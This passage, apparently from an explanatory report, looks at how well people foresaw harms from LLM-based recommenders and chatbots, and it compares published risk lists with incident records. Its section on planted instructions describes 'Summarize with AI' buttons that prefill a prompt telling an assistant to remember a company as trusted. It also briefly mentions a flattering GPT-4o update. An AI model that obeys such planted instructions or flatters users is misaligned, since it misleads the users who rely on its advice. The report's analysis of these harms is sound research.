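| 50 | 26.25 | 23.75 | 11% more places |
| 10 | 6.25 | 3.75 | 67% more places |
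| 5 | 3.75 | 1.25 | Three times as many |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Every place |

If a million people each open a ten-post feed, older authors get 6.25 million appearances and younger ones 3.75 million. Real scores tend to cluster in the middle, with few at the top, which would usually narrow the gap, but a short list still magnifies a small preference.

The gap can grow again if the service treats past attention as a sign of quality. In the 2026 study, even when the models saw only text, the people who wrote the chosen posts had an average of about 57,000 followers, compared with 6,300 for those who wrote the rest. A few huge accounts pull such averages up. When Pagan and colleagues also showed the models each post's likes and reposts, the average for chosen authors rose to about 116,000. Most existing demographic gaps also widened when the models could see engagement and account data, though older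 authors lost some of their advantage.

### Guessing what a new user wants

An LLM with almost no information about a user may base its recommendations on stereotypes. In 2023, Jizhi Zhang and colleagues showed that ChatGPT's music and film recommendations changed when the request mentioned characteristics such as gender or race. *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting* (Andre, Dyer and colleagues, 2025) tested small models from Google and Meta on users with no history. Each model chose 20 items from a list of 500.

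Action films made up 35% of the recommendations for a user with no description, 40.5% for "a boy" and 14.8% for "a girl". When a larger version of the Google model made recommendations for the user with no description, 91.3% of the films were Western. The list of highly rated films was probably mostly Western to begin with, which would explain some of that figure. Telling the model that the user was an action fan reduced the differences between groups, so the problem should shrink as a service learns a user's tastes.

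The same study also covered college recommendations, where a poor list could do lasting harm, whereas a girl who gets too few action films can search for one. Adding one characteristic, such as gender or nationality, changed about 8 of the 20 colleges on average. Some of those changes may be useful, since a French student may want to study in France, but the study could not separate personalisation from prejudice.

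A system can also be wrong about people it has plenty of data on. In *EchoTrace*, GPT-4o wrote profiles of film viewers from their histories. It got gender wrong in 25% of cases, age group in 74% and occupation in 93%. It often listed the occupation as film critic, an occupation nobody in the data had given. These guesses would be harmless if the system didn't use them, but they became part of the data used for later recommendations.

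Park and colleagues then simulated five rounds in which each system learned from its own recommendations. The errors persisted, and groups of users moved further apart in the LLM systems than in an older recommender. Park and colleagues assumed that users accepted every recommendation, so the simulation is more a test of extreme conditions than a forecast.

### Descriptions that appeal to machines

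Shops may now have to write product descriptions that appeal to a customer's AI assistant as well as to the customer. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito and colleagues had models choose between a person's description and a model's description of the same product, academic paper or film. Żatuchin re-analysed the results in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026). The five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time.

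Żatuchin found no sign that a model especially favours its own writing, though the study could have missed an effect smaller than about 4 percentage points. A seller who rewrites a page with any popular LLM may therefore gain an advantage with all of them. A potter who writes her own descriptions could lose sales to a competitor who uses an LLM and whose bowls are no better, and customers who trust the assistant would never see the comparison.

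In the runs that recorded the order of the two descriptions, order alone also decided the choice for a median of 40% of items. One model chose the second description nine times in ten, and another chose the first about as often. Software can cancel out this effect by asking several times in different orders, but that costs more.

Search software has a similar preference for LLM-generated text. Sunhao Dai and colleagues named it "source bias" in 2023, and *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) cites later studies that found it for AI-made images and videos. The bias may be correctable, since *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) traces much of it to the examples used to train software to judge relevance, and reports two changes that reduced it. The models in the product experiment date from 2024 or earlier,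 so current assistants may behave differently.

### Books and restaurants that do not exist

An LLM that writes out recommendations word by word can invent items. In *EchoTrace*, 4% of the recommended films, 7% of the books and 13% of the local businesses were not in the data, including a restaurant called "BistroChili's". That system used OPT-6.7B, a weak model from 2022, so these rates are weak evidence about current products.

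A shop can avoid recommending products that don't exist by checking each suggestion against its catalogue or by letting the model produce only valid product codes. A chatbot giving general advice may have no catalogue to check. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list in which 10 of the 15 books did not exist, because a freelance writer had relied on AI. Readers lost little more than time, but an invented mountain trail could put a walker in danger.

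### Planted instructions

In February 2026 Microsoft explained how the hidden instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons work. Clicking the button opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company behind the website as a trusted source. If the assistant stores that instruction, it may favour the company weeks later, when the user has forgotten the button.

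Microsoft searched 60 days of links from emails and found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. The OECD monitor's automated entry wrongly gives the number of companies as more than 50. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free software makes the buttons easy to add, and its makers advertise it as a "growth hack".

As with other hidden instructions, the resulting bias is a harm that neither the user nor the assistant's maker intends, but its size is unknown. Microsoft reports that the instructions' success varied between assistants and over time, and that some earlier tricks no longer worked on its own assistant. Its examples of damage, such as a small business losing its savings on cryptocurrency, are hypothetical.

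The makers of assistants had been warned in 2023, when Kai Greshake and colleagues showed that instructions hidden in outside text could take control of LLM applications and persist if the application saved them to memory. Companies later gave their assistants long-term memory and let links fill in prompts. Each feature is useful alone, but together they let a stranger's website write to the assistant's memory when a user clicks a link.

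### Advertising in assistants

Sergey Brin and Larry Page, who founded Google, wrote in 1998 that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers". The same incentive applies to assistants, which also know more about the user and usually give one answer instead of a page of links.

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. It said it would label them, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT recommends. Separation matters because people in a 2024 experiment by Brian Tang and colleagues struggled to notice advertisements that a chatbot had worked into its replies. Outsiders cannot easily check whether a company keeps such promises. They could compare answers from accounts with and without advertisements, but small differences would be hard to distinguish from the normal variation in a chatbot's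 replies.

### What only the platforms know

Nearly all of this evidence comes from offline tests, in which a model ranks a fixed list or researchers compare its choices with old records. These tests can show that a model favors news or AI-written descriptions, but not whether anyone clicked, bought something worse, changed their politics or lost income.

The companies have the data that could answer those questions, but they mostly publish results that show gains. The job site Indeed, for example, reported that its LLM-written notes increased job applications and later success, but it did not compare groups of applicants. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems*, point out that researchers have hardly studied discrimination against the people who supply the items, because they rarely know those people's race or gender. The lack of studies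 does not mean that this discrimination is rare.

Outsiders can sometimes measure effects anyway. In 2025 Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reported an experiment with 1,256 users of X, who installed a browser extension that used an LLM to reorder their feeds for ten days. Showing less hostile political content made people feel warmer towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and showing more of it had the opposite effect. A platform could therefore use the same technology to reduce hostility. Since October 2025, EU law has also let approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms, which could eventually replace some of the offline tests.

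### The four tests applied to recommenders

Services added LLMs at different times and seldom publish what they tested first. The last column therefore lists only the precautions that are public.

| Harm | Earliest forecast found | Named? | Mechanism explained? | Likelihood or scale estimated? | Acted on before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity bias | Research on older systems; the 2023 survey for LLMs | Yes | Yes | Only in offline tests | Not known |
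| Narrower recommendations | Pariser, 2011 | Yes | Partly: personalisation, but not faulty training rewards | Only in offline tests | Not known |
| Radicalisation | Tufekci, 2018 | Yes | Partly | No; no good evidence yet of harm from LLM recommenders | Not known for LLMs; YouTube changed its older system in 2019 |
| Unequal exposure of authors and sellers | Research on older systems | Yes | Partly | Only in offline tests, mostly from 2026 | Not known |
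| Stereotyped suggestions for new users | Zhang and colleagues, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Only in offline tests | Not known |
| Preference for AI-written text | Dai and colleagues, 2023 | Yes | Partly: the cause is still in dispute | Only in offline tests | No known action |
| Invented items | Weidinger and colleagues, 2021, on false information | Only in general terms | Yes | Only in offline tests | Partly: some systems can produce only valid items |
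| Planted instructions | Greshake and colleagues, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Microsoft counted attempts in 2026, but not their effects | Partly: filters that did not stop every attempt |
| Advertising that biases advice | Brin and Page, 1998, on search engines | Yes | Yes | No | Partly: OpenAI promised labels and separation |

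## Comparing lists of risks with records of incidents

When foresight is judged one harm at a time, the conclusion can depend on which harms are chosen. Several research groups have instead compared whole lists of risks with collections of incidents. These comparisons cover far more cases, but most measure how much attention people paid to a risk, which is not quite the same as foresight.

### Developers, researchers and the news

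Developers who share a model on Hugging Face can describe it in a model card. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected all 461,181 cards on the site in July 2024 for *The AI Model Risk Catalog*. Only 14% had a section on risks, down from 17% in 2022. Most of those sections contained only the template's placeholder text, and 96% were exact copies of other sections. Only 2,672 cards had risk text of their own.

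The researchers used GPT-4o to extract the risks from the cards and sort them into seven categories. They sorted 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database in the same way. They represented researchers' expectations with 967 risks that a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had compiled from 43 published frameworks.

| Category | Developers' cards | Researchers' lists | Incidents |
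|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | About 40%, together with the next row | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | See above | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

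Developers wrote mostly about faults they could find by testing a model, such as poor results on texts longer than 128 tokens. Researchers gave much more space to inequality, concentrated power and damage to the environment. Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups tend to overlook malicious use and misinformation. The gap in coverage of malicious use is large for developers but fairly small for researchers.

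### What the shares leave out

A harm can have a small share of the total and still have been foreseen. Overreliance makes up only 7% of the researchers' list, but that is about 68 entries, compared with about 17 incidents. Developers mention malicious use roughly 1,500 times, although this is only 4% of their total. Because the shares add up to 100%, a developer who writes more about bias lowers the share for malicious use, even while writing just as much about malicious use as before.

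Many of those mentions are also copies. Rao and colleagues counted all 37,401 mentions in the cards, including duplicates, because the same risk can also appear in several papers or news reports. But a developer who adapts someone else's model and keeps its card may not have thought about the risks.

The comparison also ignores dates, so a developer who read about a scandal in 2023 and mentioned the danger in a 2024 card gets as much credit as one who predicted it. And the incidents involve many kinds of AI, including a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray and an image search for chief executives in which the first woman shown was a Barbie doll. Incidents like these are not evidence of whether chatbot developers anticipated the effects of chatbots.

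The largest gap is in misuse, which does not count as unintended harm. With misuse excluded, misinformation is the only category that makes up a smaller share of both developers' and researchers' listed risks than of recorded incidents. It accounts for 17% of incidents, 10% of the risks in developers' cards and 7% of those on researchers' lists. But Weidinger and colleagues named false information as a risk and explained its cause in 2021, so its low share on researchers' lists is poor evidence that researchers missed it.

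News coverage can distort incident counts even more. Suppose chatbots give 1,000 people a wrong dose in a year and help criminals defraud 100. If journalists report 1 in 100 of the wrong doses and half of the frauds, a database built from news reports will contain 10 wrong doses and 50 frauds. Fraud will look five times as common as wrong doses when it is a tenth as common.

A few people also have a large influence on what enters a database. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), 123 named contributors made 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions to the AI Incident Database. The database's counts are probably reasonable minimums for most harms, but their proportions may be unreliable. Aviation has the same problem with the voluntary safety reports that pilots and others send to a long-established NASA scheme. According to *The Agent Incident Registry*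 (2026), NASA warns that these reports cannot be used to estimate how often problems occur or whether they are becoming more common.

The results also depend on which collection of incidents is used. Attacks on AI systems and security flaws in them made up about 1% of the incidents that Rao and colleagues sorted, but 9% of those in *RiskNet* (2026), a newer dataset drawn from news reports. The difference could reflect a real increase, different sources or different sorting.

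Researchers do not agree on what counts as one incident. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, ask whether harm that one model causes to many people is one incident or many. A database could reasonably give one entry to the flattering GPT-4o update, which reached hundreds of millions of users, and one entry to a single court case invented by a model.

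### OWASP's expert ranking

A ranking made for LLM applications avoids some of these problems. OWASP published a new edition of its list of the ten main security risks in August 2026. About 29 practitioners had scored 20 candidate risks by importance. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) compares the practitioners' ranking with one based on 6,639 incidents. Three language models had sorted these incidents into the same 20 categories or marked them as irrelevant.

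They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people each label half of 100 incidents "serious" and the other half "minor". If they choose at random, they will agree on about 50. If they agree on 60, kappa is (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.20, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

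Lambros and Wilson also used a version that gives partial credit when two ranks are close, and again got about 0.20. But the 90% interval runs from −0.16 to 0.57, so the true agreement could be moderate or no better than chance. The interval is so wide partly because they could compare only 17 of the 20 risks.

These five risks differed most in rank:

| Risk | Experts' rank | Rank by incidents |
|---|---|---|
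| Prompt injection (planted instructions) | 1 | 12 |
| Planting false material in an assistant's memory | 4 | 16 |
| Attacks through the interface that connects a model to its tools | 7 | 16 |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 |
| Use of an LLM as a weapon | 17 | 8 |

The experts may still have been right about all of them, because they scored importance, and a rare attack can be more important than a common nuisance. Prompt injection may rank low by incidents because companies defend against it, which would be another of Merton's self-defeating predictions. Attacks on memory are new, and the databases may not include them all. The 31 companies that Microsoft caught planting instructions in assistants' memories were exploiting an intended feature, so a register of software flaws might not list those cases.

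Such registers supplied 95% of the incidents. Their entries record weaknesses that people found, perhaps before anyone was hurt. The other 5% came from the AIAAIC Repository, which covers harms from all kinds of AI, including many deepfakes. The deepfakes helped raise misinformation to second place.

The language models' sorting was also unreliable. They were right about 93% of the time when they assigned an incident to prompt injection, but only 13% of the time when they assigned one to weaknesses in the databases that some applications search for relevant text. Lambros and Wilson corrected the counts for such errors, but the correction relies heavily on 1,200 incidents that one of them sorted alone. That reviewer first judged the incidents without seeing the models' answers, and disagreed with those answers in 75% of cases.

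Both researchers lead the OWASP project whose list they were testing. They disclose this and the weak agreement, and they have published their data. But they call the experts' ranking "robust" partly because four other language models did no better than the original method at ranking the risks by incidents. That result is evidence about the sorting method and doesn't show whether the experts were right. Repeating the test with the published list would add another problem. OWASP gave the incident data a quarter of the weight in the final ranking, so the list would agree with those incidents partly because OWASP had used them to make it.

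### Who suffers, and from what failure

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) covers only systems that produce text, images, audio or video. Two of the researchers read reports of 499 incidents and recorded who was harmed, how, and one or more causes for each incident.

Malicious use contributed to 198 incidents, developers' data collection methods to 86, undisclosed or unwelcome use of AI to 80, and invented facts to 56. In most incidents, the victims had not used the system. They included people whose faces appeared in fake pornography and companies that lost money to a cloned voice.

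That pattern applies less well to LLM applications. Only 219 of the 499 incidents involved systems that produced text alone. Malicious use was the most common cause for every other type of output, whereas invented facts were prominent in incidents involving text. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues acknowledge that the balance of harm between users and everyone else might change if the databases included harms that develop slowly, such as dependence.

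The researchers attributed only six of the 499 incidents to a use that the developer had failed to anticipate. The other 493 may also include failures that developers did not foresee. News reports rarely reveal what a developer expected, and the researchers could classify a surprising failure under its technical cause, such as an invented fact.

The way they built their list of harms is a better clue. They started from two earlier lists, added privacy harms from a third, and checked the result against the incidents. Of the 41 harms on the final list, they report only one that was new to the literature they had reviewed. They called it "overburdening ecosystems", meaning that machine-made material overwhelms a place meant for human work, such as a magazine's submissions page. Earlier researchers had considered how automation might affect creativity in the long run, but not the immediate burden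 on the people who had to sort through the material.

This suggests that researchers' lists named most kinds of reported harm, at least in general terms. It is weaker evidence that the lists named them in advance, because one of the earlier lists had been tested on past incidents. The researchers who read the incident reports also had to guess at some of the harms, and they assumed the worst when a report did not make clear whether anyone had suffered. For example, they treated it as a serious harm when a chatbot persuaded a woman to have her dog put down, although the decision may have been right.

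### What users complain about

Users' own reports can reveal problems that never reach the news. In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots, written between November 2022 and June 2025. They used a language model to find the complaints and sort them by the qualities that the US government's standards agency expects of trustworthy AI.

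| Complaint | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrong, inconsistent or unreliable output | 58.4% |
| Poor transparency or accountability | 16.4% |
| Weak security or unstable service | 9.3% |
| Danger to the user or others | 6.4% |
| Unfairness | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 3.9% |
| Output that users cannot explain or interpret | 1.2% |

Discrimination and toxic content made up 44% of the risks in developers' cards, but unfairness made up less than 5% of these complaints. The categories differ, so the comparison is rough. The share of complaints may also be low because unfairness is hard to see. A user can easily notice a wrong answer, but someone who gets worse advice from a chatbot because of their name would have to see another person's answer to know.

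Some complaints describe an annoyance rather than a harm, such as being unable to find an icon for the Gemini app. Others describe harms that databases of sudden events would probably miss. For example, one user compared a model update to "watching a friend being slowly lobotomized". However, people who post about chatbots on Reddit are unlikely to be typical users.

Relatives and friends can report harms that the affected person does not recognise. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) draws on 185 reports, about half from people describing someone else's experience. The survey asked whether the affected person had come to believe that the AI was conscious, which that person might not report reliably. Because the reports were volunteered, they can show how such episodes develop but not how common they are.

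### Warnings dated before the harm

The newest comparison, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to testing forecasts because it uses warnings that companies published before the incidents. US law requires companies listed on the stock market to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers collected 9,001 incidents recorded between January 2016 and September 2026. In 1,901 of them, a listed company had built or used the system and had filed reports both before and after the incident. The researchers then used language models to sort the incidents and the companies' warnings into the same 24 types of risk.

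| Did the company disclose that type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the incident | 852 | 45% |
| Only afterwards | 99 | 5% |
| Neither before nor in the next report | 950 | 50% |

In November 2024, Google's Gemini told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already disclosed that type of risk. It had not disclosed the type of harm that occurred the same month, when changes to Google's search software cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%.

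Companies had warned in advance about 62% of system failures but only 1% of harms to society, such as disinformation or damage to the news media. Part of this difference could arise because some companies disclose more risks than others. To check, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year. If the type of harm had made no difference, companies would have warned about roughly 54% of system failures and 29% of harms to society. Companies were therefore only somewhat more likely to warn about system failures than about their other incidents, but much less likely to warn about harms to society.

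The share of incidents that companies never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. This doesn't necessarily show better foresight, because many companies had simply started to mention AI. The share of America's 500 largest listed companies that named it as an important risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. Nearly half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI. If any warning of harm from AI counted, only 26% of all the incidents would have lacked one. The invented pharmacy chain showed the same problem, since the team with three vague forecasts had covered every harm.

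Companies also write these reports for investors, so they may leave out a known danger to users because it seems too small to affect profits. Alphabet, Meta and Snap, for instance, disclosed little about unsafe reliance on their chatbots, but that is not evidence of what their staff knew. The study covers cars and facial recognition as well as language models, and it leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

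### A fairer test

A fair test would start with a forecast that somebody can later mark right or wrong. Before launch, the pharmacy chain might publish the forecast "There is a 20% chance that, within twelve months, poison centres will record at least three children who received an adult dose on our chatbot's advice." This specifies the harm, the victims, the deadline, the threshold and the records that will be used to check it. The chain should also explain how it expects the mistake to happen, so that assessors can tell a correct explanation from a lucky guess.

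Forecasting researchers already know how to score such predictions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the predicted probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The pharmacy's forecast would score 0.64 if the poisonings occurred and 0.04 if they did not. One result means little, but an average over many forecasts shows whose forecasts are usually more accurate.

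Serious harms are often rare, and the Brier score distinguishes poorly between forecasts of rare events. Suppose each of 100 possible harms has a 2% chance of occurring, and two occur. A forecaster who gave every harm a 2% chance would average 0.0196. One who called them all impossible would average 0.0200, almost the same score, despite ruling out two harms that happened. The logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, would give the second forecaster an infinite penalty. Assessors should therefore use both scores and also check calibration, for example whether about one in ten of the harms given a 10% chance occur.

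A company could still score well by forecasting only the harms it understands. To prevent this, independent assessors should see the forecasts only after listing the harms that occurred, so that they cannot adjust the list to fit. Two people should then separately match the forecasts to the list and publish how often they agree. Any harms without a matching forecast would be the ones the company missed.

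No single record would be enough to make that list:

| Record | Most useful for | Weak on |
|---|---|---|
| News and incident databases | Sudden events with an identifiable victim | Slow or private harms |
| Registers of software flaws | Weaknesses in code and agents | Harms with no technical fault |
| Accounts from users and relatives | Dependence, delusions and wasted effort | Harms that nobody connects with AI |
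| Company logs | How often a product gives dangerous answers | What people did with the answers |
| Surveys and randomised trials | Small effects on many people | Rare injuries |

Warnings need to be judged differently when a precaution succeeds. The pharmacy chain could publish two probabilities, one for the chatbot with the age question and one without it. It could then count near misses, cases where the chatbot was about to recommend an adult dose until the parent entered a child's age. Hundreds of near misses would show that the warning was sound, even if no child came to harm. Sidhu and colleagues point out that other dangerous industries collect near misses systematically, but that no widely adopted system does so for AI.

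The forecasts also need to be compared with one another. A US intelligence research agency sponsored a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015, and scoring forecasts over time showed which people and methods did substantially better than simple baselines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) proposes similar tournaments for AI progress over the next 6 to 24 months. Organisers could run one for harms, with entries from company staff, outside researchers, users and language models. A useful baseline would be a forecast that last year's rates will continue, since entries that are no more accurate than that add little.

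A period of 6 to 24 months would suit harms such as wrong doses and leaked data, but loneliness and lost careers would need later checks. For deaths and other rare harms, a clear result would also require data from many products or many years. Forecasts of how often a model gives harmful answers could be checked much sooner. For example, before releasing a model, a company could predict how many conversations in a million will contain an answer that encourages a delusion, then have outsiders check a sample of its logs a month later.
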